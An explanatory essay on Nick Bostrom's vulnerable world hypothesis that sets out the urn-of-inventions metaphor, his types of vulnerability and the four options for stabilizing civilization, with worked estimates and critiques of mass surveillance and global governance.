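# Bostrom's four options for stabilizing a vulnerable world

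## What the vulnerable world hypothesis says and where the four options come from

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first moves well away from its present order of limited policing, limited global governance and widely differing human motives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the hypothesis in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper in Global Policy, and listed four ways civilization might in principle survive if it is true: restricting technological development, changing the range of human motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance. Bostrom holds that the hypothesis is a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but he does not conclude that strengthening either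 would be desirable overall.

The EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* entry traces the idea to a November 1945 speech in the House of Lords, in which the philosopher Bertrand Russell asked whether a scientific society can continue to exist or must inevitably destroy itself (Hansard, 1945). Many others discussed the idea in the decades before Bostrom's paper, but the paper was the first in-depth analysis known to the scientist Michael Nielsen, who commented on it at length in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023).

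### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is an idea, a discovery or an invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been shades of gray (moderately harmful or a mixture of good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful technology policy. People cannot return a ball to the urn, because they have no way to un-invent what they have invented.

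A black ball, as Bostrom uses the term, is a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it. European ships and weapons ruined many indigenous societies in the Americas and Australia. Bostrom accepts that one could regard those inventions as a black ball for these societies, but the societies did not invent them. He also uses "technology" broadly, to include scientific ideas, institutional designs, organizational techniques and ideologies as well as machines. Restricting technology is therefore a far more demanding option than banning certain devices.

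Because the urn already contains its balls, the metaphor raises the question of whether the future is settled. In *How civilization could destroy itself*, a 2019 TED interview, the interviewer Chris Anderson said he wanted to believe that present decisions determine which balls come out. Bostrom answered that if people keep inventing, they will eventually draw every ball. He finds a weak form of technological determinism plausible; for example, a society is unlikely to use both flint axes and jet planes. What people do with a technology still depends on their choices, but his argument needs only modest assumptions about those choices, such as that among millions of people a few would use a very destructive tool if they had one.

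### Easy nukes

Bostrom uses an alternative history of the atomic bomb to show what a black ball might be like. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he conceived the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb later turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in the right way, had been enough instead.

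Szilard could then hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without explaining his reasons, and explaining them would have spread the dangerous idea. Bostrom supposes that Szilard succeeds as far as he plausibly could. With Albert Einstein's help, he convinces President Roosevelt, who bans nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. Physicists shut out of the field speculate about the reason, and some work it out and tell colleagues. Laboratory staff let details slip, spies carry them abroad, and scientists in other countries make the discovery independently.

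The government could instead try to get rid of the ingredients, but metal is too basic to civilization to eliminate. A ban on glass would leave pieces scattered around, and some people would hide batteries before the police could seize them. Sooner or later nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what happens would blow up many cities. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, the survivors abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, under strict surveillance and the threat of execution for possessing forbidden materials. In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb, but the knowledge would still be available to the next society that learns to make glass and generate current.

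Bostrom writes that "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard". It was luck because nobody could have known this before doing the physics. Anderson also objected that if large nuclear explosions were easy to set off, they would have happened naturally, and the Earth would never have been stable enough for life. Bostrom replied that some things are easy to do on purpose but almost never happen by chance, such as stacking ten blocks. Nielsen makes the same point about dangerous discoveries in general, which tend to come from a search guided by understanding and seldom from accident. He also calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion costs about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices, which makes the thought experiment seem less fanciful. Energy is therefore not what made the bomb expensive, though this does not show that a cheap way to build one exists.

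### The hypothesis and its terms

In its loose form the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is a conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point have capabilities that make civilizational devastation extremely likely, "unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He defines that condition by three features of the present world order:

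1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States lack the real-time surveillance and interception they would need to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to commit an illegal act, even an act that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly rejects.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states or to protect global commons, particularly where vital national security interests are involved.
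3. Diverse motivations. A large population of individuals and states has a wide range of recognizably human motives. Many act largely from self-interest, in the form of money, power, status or convenience. A few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of a government above states. Bostrom's notion also covers states' incomplete control over individuals. Even well-run states fail to prevent some murders. Societies survive this because one murderer can usually kill only a few people, but they might not if individuals had much greater destructive power.

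"Devastation" means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. With about eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is some 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of world population, that is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. The economic threshold has no precedent either. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and output mostly recovered within a few years.

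Bostrom sets the bar below human extinction, though he mentions a separate "existential-risk" version of the hypothesis that sets it at extinction. He chose the lower bar because he wants to ask whether the dangers of staying in the default condition are bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to the drastic changes needed to leave it. A catastrophe short of extinction could be bad enough. He suggests that people who deeply distrust government surveillance would presumably still accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. Someone who values national sovereignty might reasonably prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust. The lower bar makes it easier for the hypothesis to be true, and means that a world could be "vulnerable" in Bostrom's sense without any threat to the survival of the species.

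Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable, given the evidence, to feel at all confident that it is false. When Anderson asked him whether our world is vulnerable, he said it was hard to tell. The urn may well hold several black balls, but it may also hold "golden balls" that protect against them, and he does not know in which order they will come out. The economist Robin Hanson, who doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive, also noted in Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that Bostrom does not claim our world is vulnerable. Nielsen contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the idea that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even if it stays in the default condition. He treats the two as the ends of a continuum, so a person may well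 doubt both.

### Four ways for a world to be vulnerable

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by what would cause the disaster. In a Type-1 vulnerability, of which easy nukes is the model case, mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual, the people who would want to cause it, is enough to devastate civilization. No one person has to be able to do this alone, because hundreds of people could each destroy a city without coordinating. Bostrom thinks such an outcome nearly follows from the law of large numbers, given some small chance that a randomly chosen person would want to cause such destruction, whether from hatred, delusion, revenge or curiosity. He considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion.

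A technology counts as a Type-1 vulnerability if it makes extreme harm moderately easy or moderate harm extremely easy. Bostrom illustrates the trade-off with two cases that differ only in the weapon produced. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people must work for a year to produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Terrorist organizations such as Aum Shinrikyo or Al-Qaeda would become considerably more dangerous, but most cities would probably escape, and the case might not amount to a civilizational vulnerability at all. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same effort produces a biological agent that can kill billions from a single point of release. This case is Type-1 because the first group to succeed would pass the 15 per cent threshold, whereas reaching it with the small bombs would take about 12,000 of them if each killed 100,000 people. Bostrom expects that civilization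 in the bio-doom world would probably be gone within a few years.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilization, and ordinary motives give them an incentive to do so or to risk it. Bostrom's example, "safe first strike", is a variation on the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union together held about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak. By the mid-1960s each side could probably have retaliated after an attack, in large part because its missile submarines were so hard to find, and this made striking first less tempting. In Bostrom's scenario, a new technology makes the submarines easy to track, and missile launches cannot be detected in time. Whoever attacked first would survive largely intact and destroy the other side. Even if neither government wanted a war, each might attack for fear that the other, equally afraid, was about to. *How vulnerable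 is the world?*, a 2021 essay by Bostrom and van der Merwe for general readers, makes the scenario worse by supposing that the weapons are also easy to hide, so the two sides could not verify a disarmament treaty.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a very large number of actors each contribute a tiny amount to the harm. In "worse global warming", Bostrom supposes that the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, so that ordinary emissions cause 15 or 20 degrees Celsius of warming instead of about three. Fossil fuels might also be more plentiful and clean energy more expensive. No driver or electricity user could cause devastation alone, but they all have everyday reasons to keep driving and using electricity, and their combined emissions would be ruinous.

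The remaining type, which Bostrom labels Type-0, is an accident in which responsible people unknowingly set off a technology's hidden risk. His example is "surprising strangelets", in which a high-energy physics experiment starts converting ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have analyzed this risk and found it negligible, but Bostrom worries that their analysis could contain a mistake. He cites the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test as a precedent. American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction.

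Bostrom counts a disaster as Type-0 only if it results from bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate, meaning that even well-coordinated actors would have decided to proceed. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. Suppose they had found a 1 per cent chance, and that settling the matter would have taken ten more years. They might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Nobody would have intended to ignite the atmosphere, but Bostrom classes such a case as Type-2a because rivalry would have led them to take the risk.

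### From the hypothesis to the four options

Bostrom calls a world stabilized with respect to a given vulnerability if it has left the default condition in a way that keeps the vulnerability from causing a catastrophe. The four options come from the wording of the hypothesis, which predicts devastation only if technological development continues and all three features of the default condition persist. Each option removes one of these four conditions.

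| Condition in the hypothesis | Option that removes it |
|---|---|
| Technological development continues | Restrict technological development |
| Motives are diverse | Ensure that there is no large population of actors with a "wide and recognizably human distribution of motives" |
| Capacity for preventive policing is limited | Establish extremely effective preventive policing |
| Capacity for global governance is limited | Establish effective global governance |

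The second option is to change what people want so that they would not use the dangerous technology. Describing it only as ensuring that nobody would use the technology is too broad, because the other options share that aim. Somebody who still wishes to destroy a city, and holds back only because the police are watching, has not changed in the relevant way. Measures that reduce the number of independent actors by getting them to coordinate are also excluded, since Bostrom discusses those under governance. The second option, as he treats it, changes the preferences of a more or less constant population.

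Some descriptions of the second option, including some of Bostrom's own, are looser than the 2019 paper's. In the TED interview he discussed it under the word "eliminate", which he said could mean incarcerating or killing dangerous individuals or persuading them to a better view of the world. This combines two options that the 2019 paper keeps separate, since locking people up doesn't change their motives. The 2021 essay is closer to the paper. In it, Bostrom and van der Merwe describe re-engineering human nature to remove the apocalyptic residual, along with the readiness of powerful actors to risk devastation for national security and of ordinary people to put convenience ahead of the common good. On this reading, the second option applies to Type-2a and Type-2b vulnerabilities as well as to would-be mass murderers.

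The derivation shows where one could intervene, but not whether the intervention would work. If one of the four conditions no longer holds, the hypothesis no longer predicts devastation, but devastation could still happen. How much the world would have to change depends on the particular black ball. For example, perfect policing inside every country would not stop two governments in a safe first strike standoff from attacking each other, and a treaty between them would not stop an individual who could cause mass destruction with a sheet of glass and a battery. Bostrom therefore presents the four options as theoretical possibilities, and he later argues that the first two offer only limited protection.

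## Bostrom's assessment of the four options

Bostrom treats restricting technology and changing motives as useful supplements, and turns to policing and global governance because he finds nothing else that would give civilization a general defense. He says almost nothing about the potential downsides of these two options, partly because they are already well known, and he warns readers not to infer that the objections are weak. He thinks the strength of the reason for building both capacities is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and he leaves open whether that reason outweighs the objections.

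### Restricting technological development

Because "technology" in Bostrom's sense includes ideas and ways of organizing people, a general halt would mean giving up nearly all inventive activity worldwide. Bostrom considers this unrealistic and thinks it would be disastrous if it succeeded. He uses "existential catastrophe" to include the permanent loss of humanity's potential for a much better future, even if no one dies. A civilization that stopped inventing for good would suffer such a loss, which he calls "permanent stagnation".

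Bostrom considers it more reasonable to give up particular lines of research. His main example is laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. The difficulty of enrichment helps keep nuclear weapons out of most people's hands. A method that needed less energy or a smaller plant would make the weapons easier to build, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that. He thinks the world would probably be better off if enrichment became harder. He also advises people to think twice before speeding up the development of DNA synthesis machines, which build genetic material to order. He doubts that helping amateur biologists make glow-in-the-dark house plants is worth giving many more unaccountable people the means to do something dangerous.

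These examples apply differential technological development, a principle Bostrom proposed in 2002. The principle is to slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce it. Following it can make a difference even if people will eventually develop every possible technology, because they can still influence the order. Ideally, a defense arrives before the weapon it protects against. If it can't, a shorter gap between the two means the world depends on luck or stopgap measures for less time. Delaying dangerous technologies may also help if societies are gradually getting better at handling them.

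Scientists sometimes defend risky work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. Bostrom replies that if a scientist's efforts had no effect on the date of a discovery, they would be a waste of time and money. If the work brings the discovery forward by even a month, the world may be exposed for an extra month to a threat it can't yet counter.

To apply the principle, people need some idea of what they are about to invent. In the original urn metaphor, nobody can predict a ball's color, so nobody can choose which to draw first. Bostrom suggests imagining instead that the balls' textures give clues to their color and that elastic bands connect some balls, so that pulling out one drags others along. He accepts that applying the principle correctly is difficult. If a defense is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if attackers keep the advantage however far technology advances,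 slowing the weapon's development only postpones the danger, so the principle can't solve the problem alone.

### Changing motives

In a Type-1 vulnerability, the danger comes from the few people who want mass destruction, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual". He estimates that changing the motives of half of them might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be. If one person could use it to devastate civilization, reducing the number of willing people from 8,000 to 4,000 would achieve almost nothing.

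Bostrom does not show his calculation, but the following reconstruction gives the same figures. Let R be the number of people who would use the technology destructively, and N the number needed to devastate civilization. Devastation follows if N is no greater than R. Bostrom assumes that N is spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so it is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. Suppose its possible values cover k orders of magnitude, up to R. Halving R prevents devastation only if N lies between R/2 and R. That interval spans log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, orders of magnitude, so halving R helps in about 0.30/k of cases. This is 10 per cent for k = 3 and 5 per cent for k = 6.

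With a residual of 8,000 people, or one in a million, and a minimum of one attacker, k is about 3.9, and halving the residual reduces the risk by about 8 per cent. Halving the risk would require shrinking the residual to about 90 people, a reduction of almost 99 per cent. These results depend on the logarithmic assumption, which Bostrom calls only arguable. Halving the residual would be much more useful if there were reason to think that most dangerous technologies would need nearly as many attackers as now exist.

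Type-2b vulnerabilities involve ordinary motives, so a change in motives would have to reach a large part of humanity. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person some fraction of their annual income but devastates civilization if half the world's people take it. He suspects that a gain of less than 1 per cent of income could tempt half the population, which would fit with how little most people give to global charity, though he adds that people might sacrifice more to avoid contributing to a harm than they would to do good. If a dramatic increase in altruism raised the gain needed to tempt half the population from 1 to 2 per cent, civilization would then survive technologies that save people between 1 and 2 per cent of their income, but not those that save them more.

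Changing people's motives helps more when few people have access to the dangerous technology. A biological weapon might at first require equipment and skills found only in a certain type of laboratory. Screening job applicants more closely could then considerably reduce the risk until the technique became easier, and would give governments time to prepare a more lasting solution. The United States already vets people who handle dangerous pathogens, a practice that became more important after the anthrax attacks of 2001. Bostrom sees two weaknesses in such vetting. A malicious person can look for a country with laxer rules, and the controls focus on samples of microorganisms even though information and technology are increasingly the main concern.

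In a Type-2a vulnerability, only a handful of states may matter. A first-strike advantage would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Bostrom thinks it would be hard to make powerful states more peaceable, but not as hard as changing the minds of nearly everyone in the apocalyptic residual. He adds that slightly more benevolent populations might cooperate more readily and support stronger governance, even if the change were too small to avert a catastrophe directly.

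### Preventive policing and the High-tech Panopticon

Before turning to mass surveillance, Bostrom considers whether narrower measures would be enough. Secrecy fails in the easy nukes scenario, and trying to keep research secret can draw more attention to it, as happened when scientists openly debated whether to publish certain results on avian flu. Controls on materials work well when the ingredients are rare, but not when they are as common as glass and batteries. Punishment deters many criminals, but some members of the apocalyptic residual would act even if certain to be caught.

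If a Type-1 vulnerability arose, states would therefore have to detect and stop attackers while they were preparing. How feasible this is depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether the police can tell them apart from innocent activities. Bostrom finds it plausible that a state making full use of existing technology could stabilize a considerable part of the Type-1 range.

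Bostrom illustrates very intensive surveillance with the "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Everybody wears a "freedom tag", a device worn around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. It continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers may remove the tag only in places that have adequate sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles.

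The system has some protections, such as automatic blurring of intimate body parts and close monitoring of the officers. Bostrom also imagines a version in which software sends anonymized footage to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities see it with the identities restored only if at least 10 of the citizens find it suspicious. He says he chose the Orwellian-sounding name to remind readers of the full range of ways such a system could be used. He told Cherwell, Oxford University's student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", and described it as identifying what a general capacity to stabilize civilization would require.

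Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, the authorities could monitor the entire world population for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. This is correct if GDP is measured at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries, but not if it is measured at market exchange rates. In 2019, when his paper came out, the world had about 7.7 billion people, so the total would have been nearly $1.1 trillion. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output that year at $140.6 trillion at purchasing power parity and $88.5 trillion at market rates. The system would therefore have cost 0.8 per cent of GDP by the first measure and 1.2 per cent by the second. To meet Bostrom's limit at market rates, the annual cost per person would have had to fall to about $115.

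The claim now holds on both measures. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. Using the IMF's projections of world output for that year, $140 per person comes to about 0.9 per cent of GDP at market rates and 0.5 per cent at purchasing power parity. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026) puts 2025 GDP at $118.4 trillion at market rates, which also makes the cost just below 1 per cent. Part of the improvement is due to inflation, because this comparison keeps the system's price at $140 per person while GDP rises in current dollars.

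The $140 price is hypothetical, and Bostrom does not estimate what the system would cost. He expects it to become affordable because cameras, data storage and computing are getting cheaper and AI is getting better at analyzing recordings. If the system works as advertised, he thinks that at $140 it would plausibly save money overall, even without counting the prevention of catastrophes, since it could nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

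### Global governance

Perfect domestic policing would not prevent a first strike, because the danger comes from governments themselves and no higher authority can make them disarm. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control might even make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on modern governments' ability to collect taxes, conscript soldiers and spread propaganda. Better surveillance could make arms treaties easier to verify, but he finds it equally plausible that the overall effect would be harmful unless states also had reliable ways to settle their disputes.

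Bostrom writes that with effective global governance, the solution "becomes trivial". A global institution could order states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and could carry out inspections as intrusive as necessary, or it could keep an arsenal of its own in case a state tried to rearm. The solution is trivial only because he defines effective global governance as the ability to secure cooperation even from states with very strong reasons to refuse. Establishing such an institution would be the difficult part, and he says little about how to do it.

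Some Type-1 vulnerabilities would also require global governance. If one release of an engineered pathogen could kill billions of people, an attacker could endanger everyone from a single country that lacked perfect policing, even if every other country had it. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if it is otherwise well run and refuses surveillance because its constitution protects privacy. In his view, other states would have grounds for complaint. Stabilization could therefore mean compelling a free society to monitor its own citizens. In a Type-2b case such as severe global warming, a global institution could similarly force a state to cut its own emissions rather than rely on other states' efforts.

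Bostrom's argument supports only limited powers. States would need to be able to suppress acts that a very large majority of their people strongly reject, and a global institution would need to resolve disputes that could otherwise devastate civilization. The institution would not have to make states cooperate on other matters, and its power would not have to come from a treaty. In theory, one superpower would be enough if it became so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency, even by means that were not fully legitimate. Bostrom notes that such a state would presumably already amount to a weak or latent form of global governance. This arrangement could be sufficient without being desirable, since many people who want protection from a black ball would not want one country to have that much power.

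### Matching the options to the vulnerabilities

Bostrom concludes that ubiquitous surveillance and effective global governance together would stabilize most vulnerabilities and make it safe to continue technological development. He adds that either could in theory increase the danger, for instance if global coordination made effective national policing less likely. The table compares the options by type of vulnerability. Bostrom does not discuss every combination, so the row on restriction and most of the Type-0 column are inferences from his general remarks.

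| Option | Type-1: easy mass destruction | Type-2a: incentives for powerful actors | Type-2b: many small harms | Type-0: hidden risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict technology | Buys time for defenses | Can delay destabilizing weapons | Can favor less harmful alternatives | Helps if somebody suspects the risk |
| Change motives | Little help unless few people have access | More promising, as a few states may be enough | Little help against large private gains | Little help, as nobody intends harm |
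| Preventive policing | Essential in many cases | Little help, and possibly harmful | Needed mainly when harmful acts are hard to observe | Little help, as responsible actors cause the accident |
| Global governance | Needed if some states will not police | Essential | Needed if states will not regulate | Can restrain reckless actors, but not correct a shared mistake |

Leaving the semi-anarchic default condition offers no assurance against a Type-0 vulnerability because, by definition, even well-coordinated actors would go ahead. A world government that relied on the same mistaken calculations would approve the same experiment. Bostrom refers to the semi-anarchic default condition in his definitions of the other three types, but not in his definition of Type-0.

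More caution could help with a Type-0 vulnerability, as long as less careful people did not then rush ahead with the same technology. Global governance could restrain them. A better risk assessment could also reveal the danger, but Bostrom points out that an assessment reduces risk only if somebody acts on it and may spread dangerous information. He also thinks leaders with greater surveillance powers might make more foolish decisions, which would make such accidents more likely.

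### Building capacity before a threat is visible

Bostrom doubts that the world would react in time if it waited until a particular black ball came into view. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that a nuclear war could destroy them, and they could have greatly reduced the risk by giving up most of their weapons. Yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament, while the world spent well over $10 trillion, in 2018 dollars, on nuclear arms. A greater danger might produce a greater will to cooperate, but it might also come with stronger incentives to cheat. Bostrom acknowledges a more encouraging precedent in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which states phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

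International agreements take time even when the stakes are clear. Governments have to answer objections, negotiate terms and set up institutions, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. A surveillance system as elaborate as the High-tech Panopticon would take many years to build and make reliable. A dangerous discovery could leave much less time than that. Bostrom imagines that a leading laboratory publishes a biology paper, and a week later a blogger in search of readers explains how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. In an unfavorable case, the authorities would have only hours or days to respond.

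He therefore suggests that states could in theory build the capacity for intrusive surveillance in advance but leave most of it unused until an emergency. He admits that a system on standby could make oppression more likely. The argument for building early is strongest for threats that come without warning, but these are also the hardest to use as a justification, because the public would have to give up privacy before anyone could point to the danger. In the easy nukes scenario, Bostrom expects that the destruction of a few great cities would create overwhelming support for surveillance. Without such evidence, he says, the political will may never appear.

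### Partial measures in biotechnology

Bostrom recommends that anyone who wants to act begin with the fields where black balls seem most likely to appear, and most of his examples come from biotechnology. Governments could limit DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies that make DNA for customers, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Suppliers could check more carefully who their customers are. Authorities could require licenses for amateur biohacking, keep better track of key materials and equipment, and expand background checks and monitoring in certain laboratories. He also suggests better systems for whistleblowers, higher biosecurity standards worldwide, and a stronger Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.

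Funding bodies and ethics committees usually look at the risks to laboratory workers, test animals and human subjects. Bostrom thinks they should also ask whether a successful experiment would reduce the skill a bioterrorist needs. He would favor work that is mainly protective, such as monitoring disease outbreaks, strengthening public health services and improving air filters. These measures do not require universal surveillance or a world government, but they would protect against only some of the possible black balls, and perhaps only for a time.

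## The case against mass surveillance and concentrated power

Bostrom gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. One paragraph near the end of his paper lists several dangers of these measures. Better tools of social control could help despots survive rebellions. A dominant ideology or an intolerant majority could impose itself on every part of life, because people with unpopular beliefs could no longer hide. People who thought everything they said was being recorded might become guarded and bland. Most of his critics start from dangers he names himself, but they take them far more seriously than his brief treatment suggests.

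Readers also disagree about whether the critics describe Bostrom's position fairly. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how scholars study human extinction and global catastrophe, Cremer and Kemp (2024) call extreme policing and widespread surveillance his "preferred solution". Some readers objected that Bostrom only says what civilization would need if the vulnerable world hypothesis were true, and leaves open whether it is. Others answered that an author's caveats matter less than how officials are likely to read him. Bostrom's paper appeared in a policy journal with a box of policy implications at the top, and the 2021 essay for general readers includes a message to anyone with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes there might be the only way to stabilize civilization.

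The objectors are right about the text, because calling a solution "preferred" implies an overall ranking, which Bostrom declines to give. Cremer and Kemp have a stronger case about the presentation, since the box says that a general defense against easy mass destruction would require worldwide surveillance and does not add that such surveillance might still be a bad idea. Their objections to surveillance itself do not depend on how this dispute is resolved.

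### Abuse and permanence

Turnkey totalitarianism is the danger that one government builds a surveillance system for emergencies and a later government uses it for repression. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the police may activate only with a warrant. The police might obey the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and the people in charge might eventually use them against the public out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgment.

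Cremer and Kemp think the history of emergency powers makes this outcome likely. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11, 2001 attacks, and its provisions broadly underpin the American surveillance network that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Cremer and Kemp say governments tend to respond to disasters by extending their own authority, which they call the "Stomp Reflex". They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, after controlling for the size and severity of the disaster. This correlation is weak evidence that the powers caused the deaths, because a government already coping badly may use more of them, but there is better evidence that temporary powers tend to last.

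A world government would add a single point of failure. Today people can sometimes flee a tyranny, and other states can show that there are better ways to live. If a pernicious ideology or a special interest group captured a world government, Bostrom writes, it "could be game over for political progress", since the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Every ambitious group would want to control such an institution, including groups that didn't care about preventing catastrophes. A government with the power to solve a problem also may not use it well. Many states could abolish wasteful farm subsidies but keep paying them. The best reply is that Bostrom's argument supports an institution with a narrow remit, which would be less tempting to capture. But a body strong enough to disarm a nuclear power against its will could probably enforce its wishes on many other matters.

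In a note, Bostrom considers how automation could remove two restraints on rulers who might kill a large part of their own population: the risk of revolt and the damage to the economy they live on. This could happen if a centralized AI police force could suppress any resistance and robots could replace human workers. He classes this as a special case of a Type-2a vulnerability, in which several regimes together reach the threshold of devastation by harming their own citizens. He adds that the same technologies would weaken the motive for mass killing, since the police could keep the ruler in power without it and an automated economy could give everyone a high standard of living at little cost. That is a reason to expect less genocide, but not to expect freedom, and a regime that doesn't need its people's labor or obedience may last much longer than one that does.

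In an interview with UnHerd in late 2023, Bostrom said that governments had been able to collect huge amounts of information for a couple of decades but could do little with most of it, because a human analyst had to read each suspect's emails. He said AI could estimate every citizen's opinion of the government at once and write each of them a different persuasive message. Combined with facial recognition, gait recognition and credit card records, it could give a regime a good idea of what each person was doing, thinking and planning. A sufficiently powerful regime might then make itself "immune to overthrow".

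### Structured transparency and building early

Bostrom's technical answer to turnkey totalitarianism is structured transparency. Several independent parties must give permission before the system operates, and officials see only the information they legitimately need. For example, a court, an elected committee and a privacy regulator might each hold part of a cryptographic key. An official investigating a suspicious purchase of laboratory equipment would see the purchase but not the buyer's political views. Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that is very effective at its official task and also "somewhat resistant" to other uses.

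A safeguard that works only "somewhat" is modest protection against permanent tyranny. Cryptography can ensure that three institutions must agree, but it can't keep them independent, and a party that captures all three holds all the keys. If an attack might be hours away, the designers would also want the system to act before everyone had consented, and each emergency exception would make abuse easier. Bostrom himself mentions that somebody could subvert a well-intentioned project while building it, that flaws might appear only after some normal use, and that even a system that worked perfectly could inspire other governments to build copies without the democratic safeguards.

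His second reply does not require the safeguards to be perfect. A careful project started in a calm period might pre-empt a worse one that frightened governments would otherwise start in a crisis, so it could lower the total risk of totalitarianism even if its own risk were considerable. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that some future crisis would produce a badly designed surveillance system, and a 25 per cent chance that such a system would end in tyranny. The risk of tyranny by this route is then 5 per cent. A careful project that prevented the crisis system would be an improvement if its own chance of ending in tyranny were lower than that.

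The Patriot Act supports half of this reply, because it shows how quickly a government can legislate in a crisis and how much it may ask for. But the reply also assumes that the careful project would replace the reckless one. A frightened government might instead take over the existing system and remove its safeguards, and then the early start would only have saved it time. The reply's success therefore depends mostly on how hard the safeguards would be to remove, and Bostrom says the chance of achieving a resistant system in practice needs further study.

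### Weighing tyranny against devastation

In the UnHerd interview, Bostrom said that a sufficiently bad global surveillance dystopia might count as an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever overthrow it. Many collapses of civilization would not, since another civilization might arise hundreds or thousands of years later. Devastation as the vulnerable world hypothesis defines it could leave 85 per cent of humanity alive and able to rebuild. A measure that made devastation less likely could therefore make the future worse if it made lasting tyranny more likely.

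Even a small increase in the probability of tyranny could cancel the benefit of surveillance. Suppose, for illustration, that devastation counts as 1 unit of harm and lasting tyranny as 5. If surveillance lowers the probability of devastation by 10 percentage points, it prevents 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 units of expected harm. If it also raises the probability of tyranny by 2 points, it adds 0.02 × 5 = 0.10 units, which cancels the benefit. In general, the rise in the probability of tyranny that cancels the benefit equals the fall in the probability of devastation divided by the ratio of tyranny's harm to devastation's. If tyranny were 50 times as bad as devastation, a rise of 0.2 points would be enough.

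The ratio depends on one's values. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might think 1.2 billion deaths are at least as bad as decades of oppression, while someone who gives equal weight to all future generations could choose a ratio far above 50. The calculation also leaves out the chance that devastation itself leads to tyranny, as it does even in the optimistic version of easy nukes. If one devastation in ten led to lasting tyranny, preventing 10 points of devastation would also prevent 1 point of tyranny, so surveillance could directly add 3 points of tyranny instead of 2 before its benefit disappeared.

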